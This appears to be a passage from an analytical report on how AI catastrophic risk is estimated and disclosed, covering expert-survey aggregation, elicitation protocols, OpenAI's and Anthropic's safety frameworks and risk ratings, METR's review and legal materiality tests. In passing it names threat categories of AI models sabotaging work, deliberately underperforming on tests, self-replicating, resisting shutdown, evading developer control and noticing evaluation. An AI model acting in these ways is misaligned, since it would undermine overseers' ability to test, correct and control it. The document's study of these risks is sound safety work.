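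Because the step probabilities are multiplied, a low value at one step can nearly eliminate the estimated risk, and a high value at another can't make up for it. If all six steps have a 60% chance, the product is 4.7%. Lowering one step to 10% cuts the product to 0.8%, while raising one to 100% increases it only to 7.8%.

Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each of six steps to catastrophe, assuming somebody builds human-level AI. Each of 5,000 simulations picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers. Just over half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about one in twenty gave a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean of odds across the simulations was 1.6%, but when Bates asked respondents directly for the overall risk, their average was 23.2%.

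Effective Altruism Forum readers discussing *Dissolving AI Risk* objected that 1.6% can't be the overall probability. In 7.6% of the simulated worlds, the risk was above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the overall probability. If each simulation describes a world we might live in, the chance of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean, which was 9.65%.

Bates conceded that there might be no principled reason to prefer the geometric mean here, but argued that the whole distribution matters more than any average. Suppose the houses in your street have an average 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder tells you that the ones wired by a bad electrician have a 50% chance and the rest have a 1% chance. You would want to find out who wired yours before deciding whether to sell it. Similarly, on this view, a funder should spend more on learning whether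 we live in a high-risk world.

That is a good reason to publish the distribution, but the split has to correspond to something people can discover or change. One commenter pointed out that you can describe the same 10% risk as an even chance of 9.9% and 10.1%, or of 1% and 19%. Both average to 10%, but neither helps anyone decide what to do unless it matches a real difference between worlds. The survey can't show that it does, because a low answer at one step might mean that the problem is easy or only that the person answering was an optimist.

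The low-risk worlds also depend on a few people. If someone gave very low answers to several steps, the sampling scattered those answers across many simulations, and each one lowered a product that otherwise came from less optimistic respondents. When Bates removed the lowest tenth of the answers, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. Bates had also changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%, because the odds calculation doesn't work with certainties. The model also assumes that AI has to pass through every step in a single chain. A model with several independent routes to catastrophe would shift the result toward higher risk.

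Someone deciding now whether to pay for a safeguard that would cut the risk by a tenth needs only the mean. The safeguard prevents the same expected harm whether the 9.65% comes from many scenarios with similar risk or from a few with very high risk. The distribution is useful when there is time to learn more before deciding, or when a safeguard works only in some scenarios.

### Do consensus rounds silence dissenters?

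The choice of feedback in a Delphi exercise could hide the risk of catastrophe or make concern about it look like a majority view. If the panel of ten sees its median of 0.1% after each round and each expert moves halfway towards it, the mean falls from 6.6% to 1.7% in two rounds, though nobody has learned anything about AI. If the panel sees the mean instead and each expert moves halfway towards that, the mean stays at 6.6% and the median rises from 0.1% to 4.9%.

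Real panels tend to converge. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi groups were generally more accurate than a simple average of estimates from people who had not conferred. They also warned that panels could converge because of pressure to conform as well as better information. The experiments needed questions with checkable answers, so they offer little guidance on whether a lone dissenter about extinction should move toward the group's estimate.

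Deliberation changed people's forecasts of AI risk surprisingly little. The Forecasting Research Institute took the 169 participants in its tournament through four stages of deliberation over four months and rewarded them for rationales that improved other people's forecasts, but the experts and superforecasters still ended up far apart. The smaller project with 22 people looked for questions that might bring the two camps together by 2030. One of the best questions it found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

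A median can exaggerate a shift in opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed a Harvard audience before and after a talk by Soares, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 61% gave the same answer. The mean rose by six points to 56.9%, but the median jumped from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The audience was self-selected and not an expert panel, but the same arithmetic would apply to an expert panel.

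In SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework), a widely used protocol, experts write down private judgements, discuss them, and then agree on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after listening to the discussion. That observer would settle on 6.6% if they thought all ten experts equally credible, but on 0.1% if they trusted the majority. SHELF's forms keep the private judgements, but a register that copies only the agreed figure loses them.

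In the IDEA protocol, experts discuss their reasons and then revise their estimates in private, without having to agree. Analysts usually take the mean of the second-round answers, so an estimate of 50% still counts toward the result unless the discussion led the expert to change it.

### The part of the curve nobody gave

Experts often estimate a quantity, such as how many people an incident would kill, by giving its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. They think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below the first number, an equal chance of falling above or below the second, which is the median, and a 5% chance of exceeding the third. The experts specify only where the worst 5% of outcomes begins, so whoever fits a curve to their numbers decides how bad those outcomes can get and how likely each is.

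Suppose an expert gives 1, 100 and 10,000 deaths. The following three methods all match those answers exactly.

| How the analyst completes the curve | Chance of more than 1 million deaths | More than 1 billion | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke's classical model, linear scale | 0 | 0 | About 2,800 |
| Lognormal curve | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 230 million | About 5,000 |
| Log-t curve (3 degrees of freedom) | 1 in 110 | 1 in 530 | More than 1.8 million |

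The lognormal curve assumes that the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. The log-t curve uses a similar shape with heavier tails. SHELF's software offers both. There is no way to choose between them from the expert's three answers, yet the chance of a billion deaths differs more than 400,000-fold between the two.

Cooke's classical model, from *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), removes the far tail. The analyst takes the range from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave and extends it at each end, usually by 10% of its width. On a linear scale, a range of 0 to 10,000 deaths is extended to 11,000. The model spreads the top 5% of the probability evenly between 10,000 and 11,000 and assigns zero probability to anything higher. On a logarithmic scale, a range of 1 to 10,000 still stops at about 25,000.

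The same rule can inflate the tail if a second expert joins with a 95th percentile of 1 million. The range then extends to 1.1 million for both experts. The first expert's top 5% is now spread between 10,000 and 1.1 million, and the contribution of that 5% to expected deaths rises from 525 to almost 28,000, although the first expert hasn't changed any answers.

Cooke's model has the advantage of testing the experts. They also answer "seed" questions whose true answers the analyst knows, and those who do well get more weight. But on 20 seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should expect only one true answer to fall above their 95th percentile. The test can therefore catch experts whose ranges are much too narrow, but it can't show who understands the worst 1% or 0.1% of cases. An expert who does badly on the seed questions can also get zero weight, and the combined estimate then leaves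 out their view of catastrophic outcomes.

IDEA can also lose the tail when analysts rescale experts' ranges. Each expert states how confident they are that their range contains the truth. Because experts choose different confidence levels, analysts stretch or shrink the ranges to a common level, in proportion to the confidence. For example, an expert might give a best guess of 100 deaths and a range from 10 to 1,000, with 50% confidence in that range. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from 100 to 1,000 by 90/50, which puts the new upper limit at 1,720. If the expert's beliefs followed a lognormal curve, the limit should be about 27,000.

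A fitted curve can miss the answers it was fitted to. In the 2023 survey of AI authors, analysts fitted a gamma distribution to three answers from each person. This curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it generally can't match all three answers. Adamczewski found that the worst fits missed the person's 10% or 90% answer, but never the 50% one. One researcher gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. That reduced the chance of the milestone not happening by then from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000. These errors had little effect on the survey's combined results, because few curves fit that badly and the averages were about the middle of the range. An analyst who used the same curves to estimate a rare outcome would be relying on the tails, where they fit worst.

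## How do AI companies choose which catastrophes to assess, and how do they state the chances?

AI companies keep most of their internal risk registers private, but they publish frontier safety frameworks, and some now publish risk reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have released enough to show how they choose which catastrophes to assess. Neither company's published criteria include a numerical likelihood cutoff. They set some dangers aside for other reasons, such as having no way to test for them, and mostly describe the chances of the rest in words like "low".

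### Five tests at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy on severe risks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that it "remains the foundation" of its approach. The policy has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each one, OpenAI measures what its models can do and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a capability threshold. A danger gets this treatment only if it passes all five of these tests:

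| Test | What OpenAI requires | What could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm | A route that nobody can yet describe |
| Measurable | Evaluations can closely track the potential for harm | A danger with no good test |
| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | An attack that kills 500 people |
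| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those resources using the tools of 2021 | An old danger that AI makes somewhat more likely |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent it from following | A slow harm that people could still reverse |

The plausibility test depends on whether somebody can describe how a catastrophe would happen, not on how likely it is, so it can admit a one-in-a-million catastrophe and exclude a much more likely one. Kaplan and Garrick's row for "other" scenarios could never pass, because it covers the pathways that nobody has identified.

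OpenAI has a practical reason to require that the risks it tracks be measurable, since its safeguards apply once a model crosses a threshold, and a threshold is of little use without a test. But measurability has nothing to do with how likely or how bad a catastrophe is, and some of the most feared dangers are hard to measure. One is a model that can copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to keep running. OpenAI doesn't track this as a separate category because it considers the threat models too immature.

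The test for new harms can exclude a large increase in an old danger. Suppose AI raised the chance of an existing catastrophe from 1% to 1.5% through many small contributions. That would add as much expected harm as a 0.5% chance of a new, equally severe catastrophe, but only the new risk would clearly pass the test. OpenAI's wording partly avoids this problem, because an old kind of attack counts as new if AI makes it possible for people who couldn't have carried it out before.

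The last test excludes slow harms that people could feasibly remedy, whether or not anyone would. For example, people could in principle reverse a gradual concentration of power, but those who held it would have little reason to help. The 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 put "power centralization" among the five most severe AI risks.

Requiring a risk to pass all five tests makes the filter stricter than any single test. If each test wrongly rejected one in ten truly dangerous risks, and the mistakes were independent, the five together would reject 41% of them. The one-in-ten rate is hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real error rates. OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly informed the tests, so if both companies leave out similar risks, that isn't independent evidence that those risks are unimportant.

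Some of the risks that fail go into "Research Categories", for which OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. The five categories are long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. These categories can still affect decisions. For instance, if a model might be underperforming on purpose, evaluators should find a way round the problem or assume a conservative upper bound on its abilities.

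OpenAI removed persuasion, which an earlier version of the framework had covered. It said that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The company now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI published the categories it rejected and its reasons, so readers can challenge these decisions.

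OpenAI also removed the "low" and "medium" capability levels from its framework because they had not affected its decisions. The two remaining levels are "High", which requires safeguards before release, and "Critical", which requires them during development too. A model just below "High" and one far below it therefore get the same result.

### A second framework with a lower bar

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets new laws in California and the EU, covers a wider set of harms than its Preparedness Framework. It includes the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would meet this threshold but not the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm.

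Persuasion also returns, as "harmful manipulation". OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The company leaves election interference out of the Preparedness Framework but assesses it under the other document, because the two have different purposes. A reader who had only the Preparedness Framework might wrongly conclude that OpenAI didn't consider it a serious risk.

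Both documents give less attention to nuclear weapons than to biological ones. OpenAI's first reason is that building a nuclear weapon takes fissile material and specialised equipment that are very hard to get, which suggests AI is unlikely to make much difference. Its second is that much of the necessary information is classified, so nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. That is a good reason for a government to do the assessment, but it doesn't make an attack less likely.

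Anthropic made a similar decision. It used to group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, but its *Risk Report* (February 2026) narrowed the analysis to chemical and biological weapons. The company reasoned that knowledge speeds up the development of these weapons much more than that of radiological and nuclear weapons, which is held back by access to materials. Anthropic is working with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks. Both companies may well be right about the priorities, but members of the public who read these documents will learn little about how likely AI is to contribute to a nuclear attack.

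Within the categories it does assess, OpenAI leans towards caution. It has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. For example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August, after several days of tests on an upcoming model called Astra, the company announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

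If evaluators see a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, they would ignore that chance under a 50% likelihood cutoff, but under OpenAI's rule they treat the model as having crossed it. Nobody can show that the chance is exactly zero, so evaluators still have to decide whether 5% or 0.1% is small enough to count as "ruled out". OpenAI's description of the rule gives no figure.

The rule also helps only where a threshold exists. If OpenAI can't fully study nuclear risks, it presumably can't rule them out either. But the upper tiers for weapons in its governance framework are defined in terms of biological and chemical threats, so uncertainty about nuclear weapons doesn't obviously trigger anything.

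OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its published tiers describe what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, but don't include any estimate of how likely the resulting harm is.

### How Anthropic chooses

Anthropic's February report assessed four threats: sabotage by AI models, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and new ones. An appendix explains how the company chose them. In outline, it looks for:

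- high potential damage combined with high likelihood;
- a clear role for AI, beyond the danger that other technologies and background conditions already create;
- scenarios that survive a comparison with history, so that attacks which have been rare or less damaging get lower priority unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern;
- other advantages of working on a threat, for example if it would help with other threats or if an attack might come with little warning.

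The first of these can keep rare catastrophes from being overlooked if it means high expected harm. Anthropic says in a footnote that it sometimes roughly estimates expected harm and at other times reasons informally. Informal reasoning is riskier, because someone looking for threats that are both likely and damaging may pass over a very unlikely one that is damaging enough to have the largest expected harm.

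Comparing threats with history tends to understate the risk of rare catastrophes. A catastrophe with a 1% chance each year would be missing from about 60% of fifty-year records, so its absence is weak evidence against it. The comparison is more useful for common attacks, where decades of experience show what attackers usually try and how often they fail.

Anthropic uses judgment in applying this check. It acknowledges that terrorists have rarely used chemical or biological weapons and that casualties have been limited, but it still prioritizes biological weapons because the potential damage is so large. It gives chemical weapons less weight because, it argues, attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, and these would give the authorities chances to notice.

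The example of automated research shows an advantage of having no numerical cutoff. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how likely automated research was to cause a catastrophe, and the report calls the probabilities "difficult to assess". Under the old British methodology, that lack of evidence could have been a reason to leave the risk out. Anthropic kept it, partly because it could put several times as much value at stake as any other threat on the list.

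The two companies' choices differ most on cyberattacks:

| Danger | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's governance framework | Anthropic's February report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tiers | Two threat models |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tiers | No threat model of their own |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Part of "loss of control" | Threat model |
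| Nuclear weapons | Research category | Mentioned, with further research promised | Not a focus |
| Manipulation | Handled elsewhere | Exploratory | No threat model of its own |

Some of this difference probably comes from how each company defines a catastrophe. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. A cyberattack that did $300 billion of damage would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm but might not meet Anthropic's. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, the newsletter writer thezvi (2026) understands the argument that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough on their own but finds it odd to leave them out of the main threat models. Anthropic does test its models'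 hacking abilities and publishes the results elsewhere.

The wording of a category can also narrow what it covers. Anthropic's July policy sets its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons at a model that could replace the world-leading specialists such a project would need. thezvi finds this a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. A model might help in another way, perhaps by letting a moderately skilled team avoid the step that needs a specialist.

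### The case for a short list

Anthropic argues that it can develop more robust safeguards by concentrating on a few risks than by spreading its staff across many, and that these safeguards often work partly against other threats. Both claims seem plausible. A filter that blocks help with a known virus may also block some requests about an unfamiliar one, and a company with ten times as many threat models might investigate each of them badly.

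OpenAI similarly says that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Both companies also work on many of the harms they leave out of their catastrophe assessments. Anthropic, for example, has separate teams for misuse, cyberattacks and effects on jobs.

These are good arguments for giving most of the staff a short list, but weaker ones for publishing only that list, because naming a rejected risk takes far less work than assessing it. Anthropic's policy requires each risk report to state the selection criteria and the threats selected, but not the threats the company considered and rejected. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the criteria are sensible, but they can't easily check how Anthropic applied them. OpenAI's research categories are more useful for that kind of check.

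### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic states its conclusions about each threat in words. Before the first full report there was a trial version, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk from misaligned AI as "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's February 2026 report gave these ratings:

| Threat | Potential damage, according to Anthropic | Rating |
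|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Nearly as large as the other priority threats | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | Possibly several times that of any other threat | Very low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Among the most damaging events in history, if biological | Very low but not negligible |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Far beyond Covid-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

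In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned AI to "low". According to the system card for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic did so because it had become more uncertain after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

None of the February ratings includes a percentage, and thezvi knows of no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", so the chance of harm from misaligned AI might have doubled between February and August or risen a hundredfold. In the British intelligence yardstick, by contrast, "remote chance" means no more than about 5%. It is also unclear whether Anthropic considers automated research, rated "very low", less risky than the two threats whose ratings add "but not negligible".

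The size of the number matters a great deal when the possible damage is so large. Anthropic says that it is concerned about sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. Suppose that likelihood is 10%, successful sabotage would raise it to 15%, and the catastrophe would kill eight billion people. If "very low" means a 1% chance of successful sabotage, the expected toll is

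$$0.01 \times 0.05 \times 8 \text{ billion} = 4 \text{ million deaths}$$

If it means 0.01%, the expected toll is 40,000. Both chances could reasonably be called very low, but a government would probably spend very different amounts on prevention in each case.

It is also not entirely clear what the words measure. In its February discussion of automated research, Anthropic called the "risk of a catastrophe" very low, which sounds like a probability. The August report instead defines the risk from misaligned AI as the total expected harm that safeguards don't prevent. An outcome can have a low probability and still carry a large expected harm, as the billion-death outcome did in the invented register.

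Raising a rating because of uncertainty might look like mixing up two separate things, but it is often correct. Suppose an analyst has an argument that a risk is only 0.1%, is 90% sure that the argument holds, and would put the risk at 5% if it doesn't. The overall probability is

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 0.59\%$$

That is almost six times the argument's own figure, and most of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its arguments alone would probably still support "very low" but chose "low" out of caution. If the argument has a serious chance of being wrong, the higher rating is the better estimate.

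The August report also retroactively raised a February rating from "very low" to "low". thezvi locates this change in section 4, which covers chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in the same section that, for about eleven months until April 2026, the filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons did not cover those chats. Anthropic believed this safeguard was in place, so the February assessment could not have allowed for the gap. Correcting the old rating in public was useful because it shows readers how far wrong a confident "very low" can be, at least in words.

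### Can "very low" and 21.5% both be right?

Anthropic's ratings seem to contradict the panel of 272 experts, whose mean estimate was a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the two cover different periods. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each one assesses the models that exist at the time. If the experts' 21.5% were spread evenly over ten half-year periods, the chance $p$ in each would satisfy

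$$1 - (1-p)^{10} = 0.215$$

which gives $p \approx 2.4\%$. If five equally risky companies shared that chance, each would account for about 0.5% every six months. A company could perhaps call 0.5% "very low" ten times in a row, while the world as a whole faced a chance of more than one in five.

This doesn't show that Anthropic agrees with the panel. The experts assumed no new safeguards, while Anthropic counted the ones it had in place. The experts also defined catastrophe much more broadly, and the danger would probably grow over the period as models improved. But the calculation does show that readers can infer little about the total risk from a series of low ratings. thezvi would like the reports to project the risk from future models as well, so that readers could see whether safeguards are keeping up.

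Anthropic addresses one of these differences, the number of companies. For each threat, it considers both the risk its own systems add and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. It judged the risk from automated research to be "very low" in both cases. The second case is not an estimate of the industry's actual risk, because other developers may have weaker safeguards.

### Harm by routes that nobody listed

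For sabotage and misalignment, Anthropic analyses eight pathways to catastrophe. A risk could also follow a ninth that nobody has thought of. The August report gives such harm a term of its own, so that in simplified notation the total is

$$H = H_{\text{listed}} + H_{\text{unlisted}} + H_{\text{engineered}}$$

The middle term is a residual line, but it holds expected harm rather than probability. Anthropic describes this expected harm only as low. The last term covers misalignment that a person or another AI system creates on purpose.

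Anthropic's argument for a low value has changed somewhat. In February, Anthropic said it didn't believe anyone deeply understood the range of possible risks. It claimed only that the eight pathways, together with others with similar risk factors and safeguards, cover "the vast majority" of the relevant risk. In August, it made the stronger claim that its threat modelling is sufficient.

The February argument is strongest if most routes to catastrophe have something in common. Suppose nearly all of them require a model that has a persistent harmful goal and can hide it from its developers. Evidence that no current model fits that description then counts against the unlisted routes as well as the eight listed ones.

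thezvi isn't persuaded. Researchers often test a method on cases that they held back while designing it, because success on the cases they designed it for proves little. Anthropic thought of eight pathways and then explained how it had dealt with each. Unless it had developed its safeguards without those pathways in mind, its success with them is weak evidence about a ninth.

Safeguards can also increase the share of risk that comes from unlisted pathways. Suppose the listed pathways start with a 0.9% chance of catastrophe and the unlisted ones with 0.1%, so the list covers 90% of the risk. The company then adds safeguards that cut the listed risk tenfold, to 0.09%. If the safeguards don't reduce the unlisted risk, the unlisted pathways now make up more than half of what remains. Anthropic's claim that similar safeguards address similar pathways is meant to show that this won't happen, so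 the argument depends heavily on how similar the unlisted pathways are to the listed ones.

Changing an assessment's scope can also exclude some harms. The February report's definition of sabotage included inadvertent damage, such as an innocent mistake in a high-stakes setting. thezvi reports that the August version excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, and argues that recent incidents at OpenAI involved mostly incidental harm. If the August version does exclude honest mistakes, the equation would omit a catastrophe that began with one by an AI system, because its three terms cover only harm from misalignment.

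### A survey whose lowest answer was "<50%"

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined how Anthropic had reached one of its February ratings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it found the report's evidence inadequate and said that, with only that evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

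Anthropic had few tests left that could settle whether Opus 4.6 was as capable as an entry-level researcher. It had decided that a score below 0.6 on one set of research tasks would rule this out, and the model scored 0.613. On another set, the model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks. According to METR, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members about whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

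The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 0.1% and someone who put it at 49% had to tick the same box. If all 16 participants had thought the chance was 40%, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that the model fell short. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, which a reader could easily mistake for a consensus that the chance was tiny.

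A replacement for a junior researcher wouldn't itself be a catastrophe, so the risk of catastrophe should be well below the survey's figure. If the chance of such a replacement were 40% and the chance that it led to a catastrophe were 1%, the risk would be 0.4%. But the survey provides no estimate of the second probability, and without one, an answer of "less than 50%" doesn't show that the risk is "very low".

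Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but noted that people might feel pushed towards a low-risk answer in a conversation. Even without pressure, organisers who ask only those with high answers to reconsider will correct misreadings that overstate the risk and leave any that understate it.

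One of the five never directly answered the question Anthropic had meant to ask. METR considered it inaccurate to say that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, and expected Anthropic to correct the statement. The survey's wording may also have affected the answers. Anthropic told staff in the survey that their answers were one of the main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and in the key table it asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

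METR also questioned whether full automation was the right thing to rule out. AI systems might run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the research direction, and this could speed up progress enough to be dangerous. Anthropic's policy, in force since July, counts either full substitution for its researchers or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. The second condition is demanding because it requires two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if the normal rate were a ninefold improvement each year, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year.

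METR based its own view on other evidence, including its tests of the model and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR's review was also limited because Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, although Anthropic made no redactions. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording, and either a box for "<1% chance" or a space to write any percentage.

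## What do legal tests such as "foreseeable" and "material" leave out?

The threshold of 50 deaths in OpenAI's governance framework comes from a Californian law, SB 53, which covers only risks that are "foreseeable and material". A risk is material if it matters enough to a particular audience, so the risks that a materiality cutoff removes depend on whose interests count. A factory fire that puts 200 people out of work is material to the town, but a multinational with 500 such factories might never mention it to shareholders.

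### Unlikely but material

US public companies have to disclose material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court considered how this applies to events that may never happen. Basic, an industrial company, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although it was. After the merger went through, shareholders who had sold too early sued.

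Some lower courts had held that merger talks were immaterial until the two sides agreed on a price and a structure. This was in effect a likelihood cutoff, because talks that had not got that far often failed. The Supreme Court rejected this rule and told courts to weigh the probability of an event against its magnitude. It quoted an earlier judge's remark that a buyout is the most important event in a small company's life, "its death". Even talks that will probably fail can therefore be material. The Court accepted that a bright line would be easier to follow, but thought this a poor reason to ignore the law's purpose.

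American accounting rules sort possible losses by likelihood first. A loss is "probable" if it is likely, "remote" if the chance is slight, and "reasonably possible" if it falls between the two. The standard gives no percentages. The table shows how the standard applies to three invented losses.

| Possible loss | Chance | Expected loss | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 80% | $8 million | Probable: the company records it, if it can estimate the amount |
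| $1 billion | 20% | $200 million | Reasonably possible: the company describes it in a note |
| $500 billion | 0.5% | $2.5 billion | Remote: the company generally does neither |

The company leaves out the loss with by far the largest expected value. That loss could easily be material under the Supreme Court's test, and the company might have to disclose it elsewhere.

The two rules have different purposes. A balance sheet records what a company owns and owes, and it would be much less useful if it included part of the potential loss from every conceivable disaster. The accounting rule also applies only to uncertainty about a situation that already exists, such as a lawsuit, so it wouldn't cover a catastrophe caused by a future AI model, even as a "remote" loss. In 2008 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes accounting rules, proposed requiring companies to disclose certain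 remote losses if they would be severe and might come within a year. Companies objected that this would help the people suing them, and the board dropped the project in 2012.

The Supreme Court's materiality test sets no minimum probability, but its reliance on a "reasonable investor" may introduce one. If ordinary investors treat a 1-in-10,000 chance as zero, a court could decide that a reasonable investor would too.

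### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, has an unusually long list of risks. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning that the company's own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

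So a materiality test can lead a company to disclose the risk of human extinction. But the warning gives investors almost no information about how likely extinction is, because "could" covers both a one-in-a-million chance and a one-in-three chance. A company can even use the word for something that has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for describing the misuse of users' data as a possibility when the company already knew of a case.

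Anthropic's decision to include the warning is also weak evidence. A company that omits a material risk may have to compensate investors, while a warning about something that never happens usually does it little harm, so lawyers tend to include risks. Warnings still carry some legal risk, since Anthropic also tells investors that opponents might use its public statements about AI risk against it in court.

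Anthropic's prospectus doesn't give investors a probability of catastrophe. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters story about an earlier version of the prospectus, mentions that the Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI "could kill humans within the next decade" above 10%, but it doesn't make clear how many humans. The story also quotes a passage that is more useful for judging likelihood. Anthropic told investors that its models may notice when it is evaluating them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

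Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, finds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Reuters thought the warning extraordinary. Both can be right, since few if any companies have told investors that their product might end humanity, but a few sentences among 69,800 words are easy to miss. If the risk factors run to more than 15 pages, American rules also require the company to summarise the principal ones in no more than two. Many investors will presumably read only this short list.

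### A shareholder can lose only the shares

The law requires companies to describe risks to an investment, which limits how bad any outcome can look. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion. A 0.1% chance that a lawsuit bankrupts it costs shareholders an expected $1 billion. A 0.1% chance that its product kills everyone also costs them $1 billion as shareholders, because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. But the second risk also means 8 million expected deaths worldwide. Measured by shareholder losses, everything from bankruptcy to extinction is equally severe, just as every event with 1,000 or more deaths got the highest score on the British scale.

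These tests leave out harms that never reach the company. Chakravorti (2026) observes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic describes catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents as possible costs to itself. In an example from Ortutay's article, Anthropic says that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, and that this "could adversely affect our business". Chakravorti found one passing reference in the filing to people relying too heavily on AI, and none to people losing their skills through it.

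Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about harms to everyone else. The proposal has some legal basis because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. The statement would be modeled on a register of 103 AI risks that Chakravorti compiled with Oxfam from investigations, court cases, media coverage and technical reports.

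That register would correct one omission, but its examples are harms that somebody has already suffered. They include the decline of a doctor's skills in Poland and a moderator in Kenya having to label traumatic material. A statement built mainly from such records could therefore leave out a catastrophe that has never happened, whereas the investors' document at least contains the word "existential".

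### Three cases under California's law

SB 53 has a wider audience in mind, since its purpose is to protect the public. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" has to meet all of these conditions:

- It is a "foreseeable and material risk" arising from a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
- The model "will materially contribute" to the harm.
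- The harm kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or costs over $1 billion in damaged or lost property.
- The harm comes from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

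The definition excludes information that is already public in a similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving a model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations.

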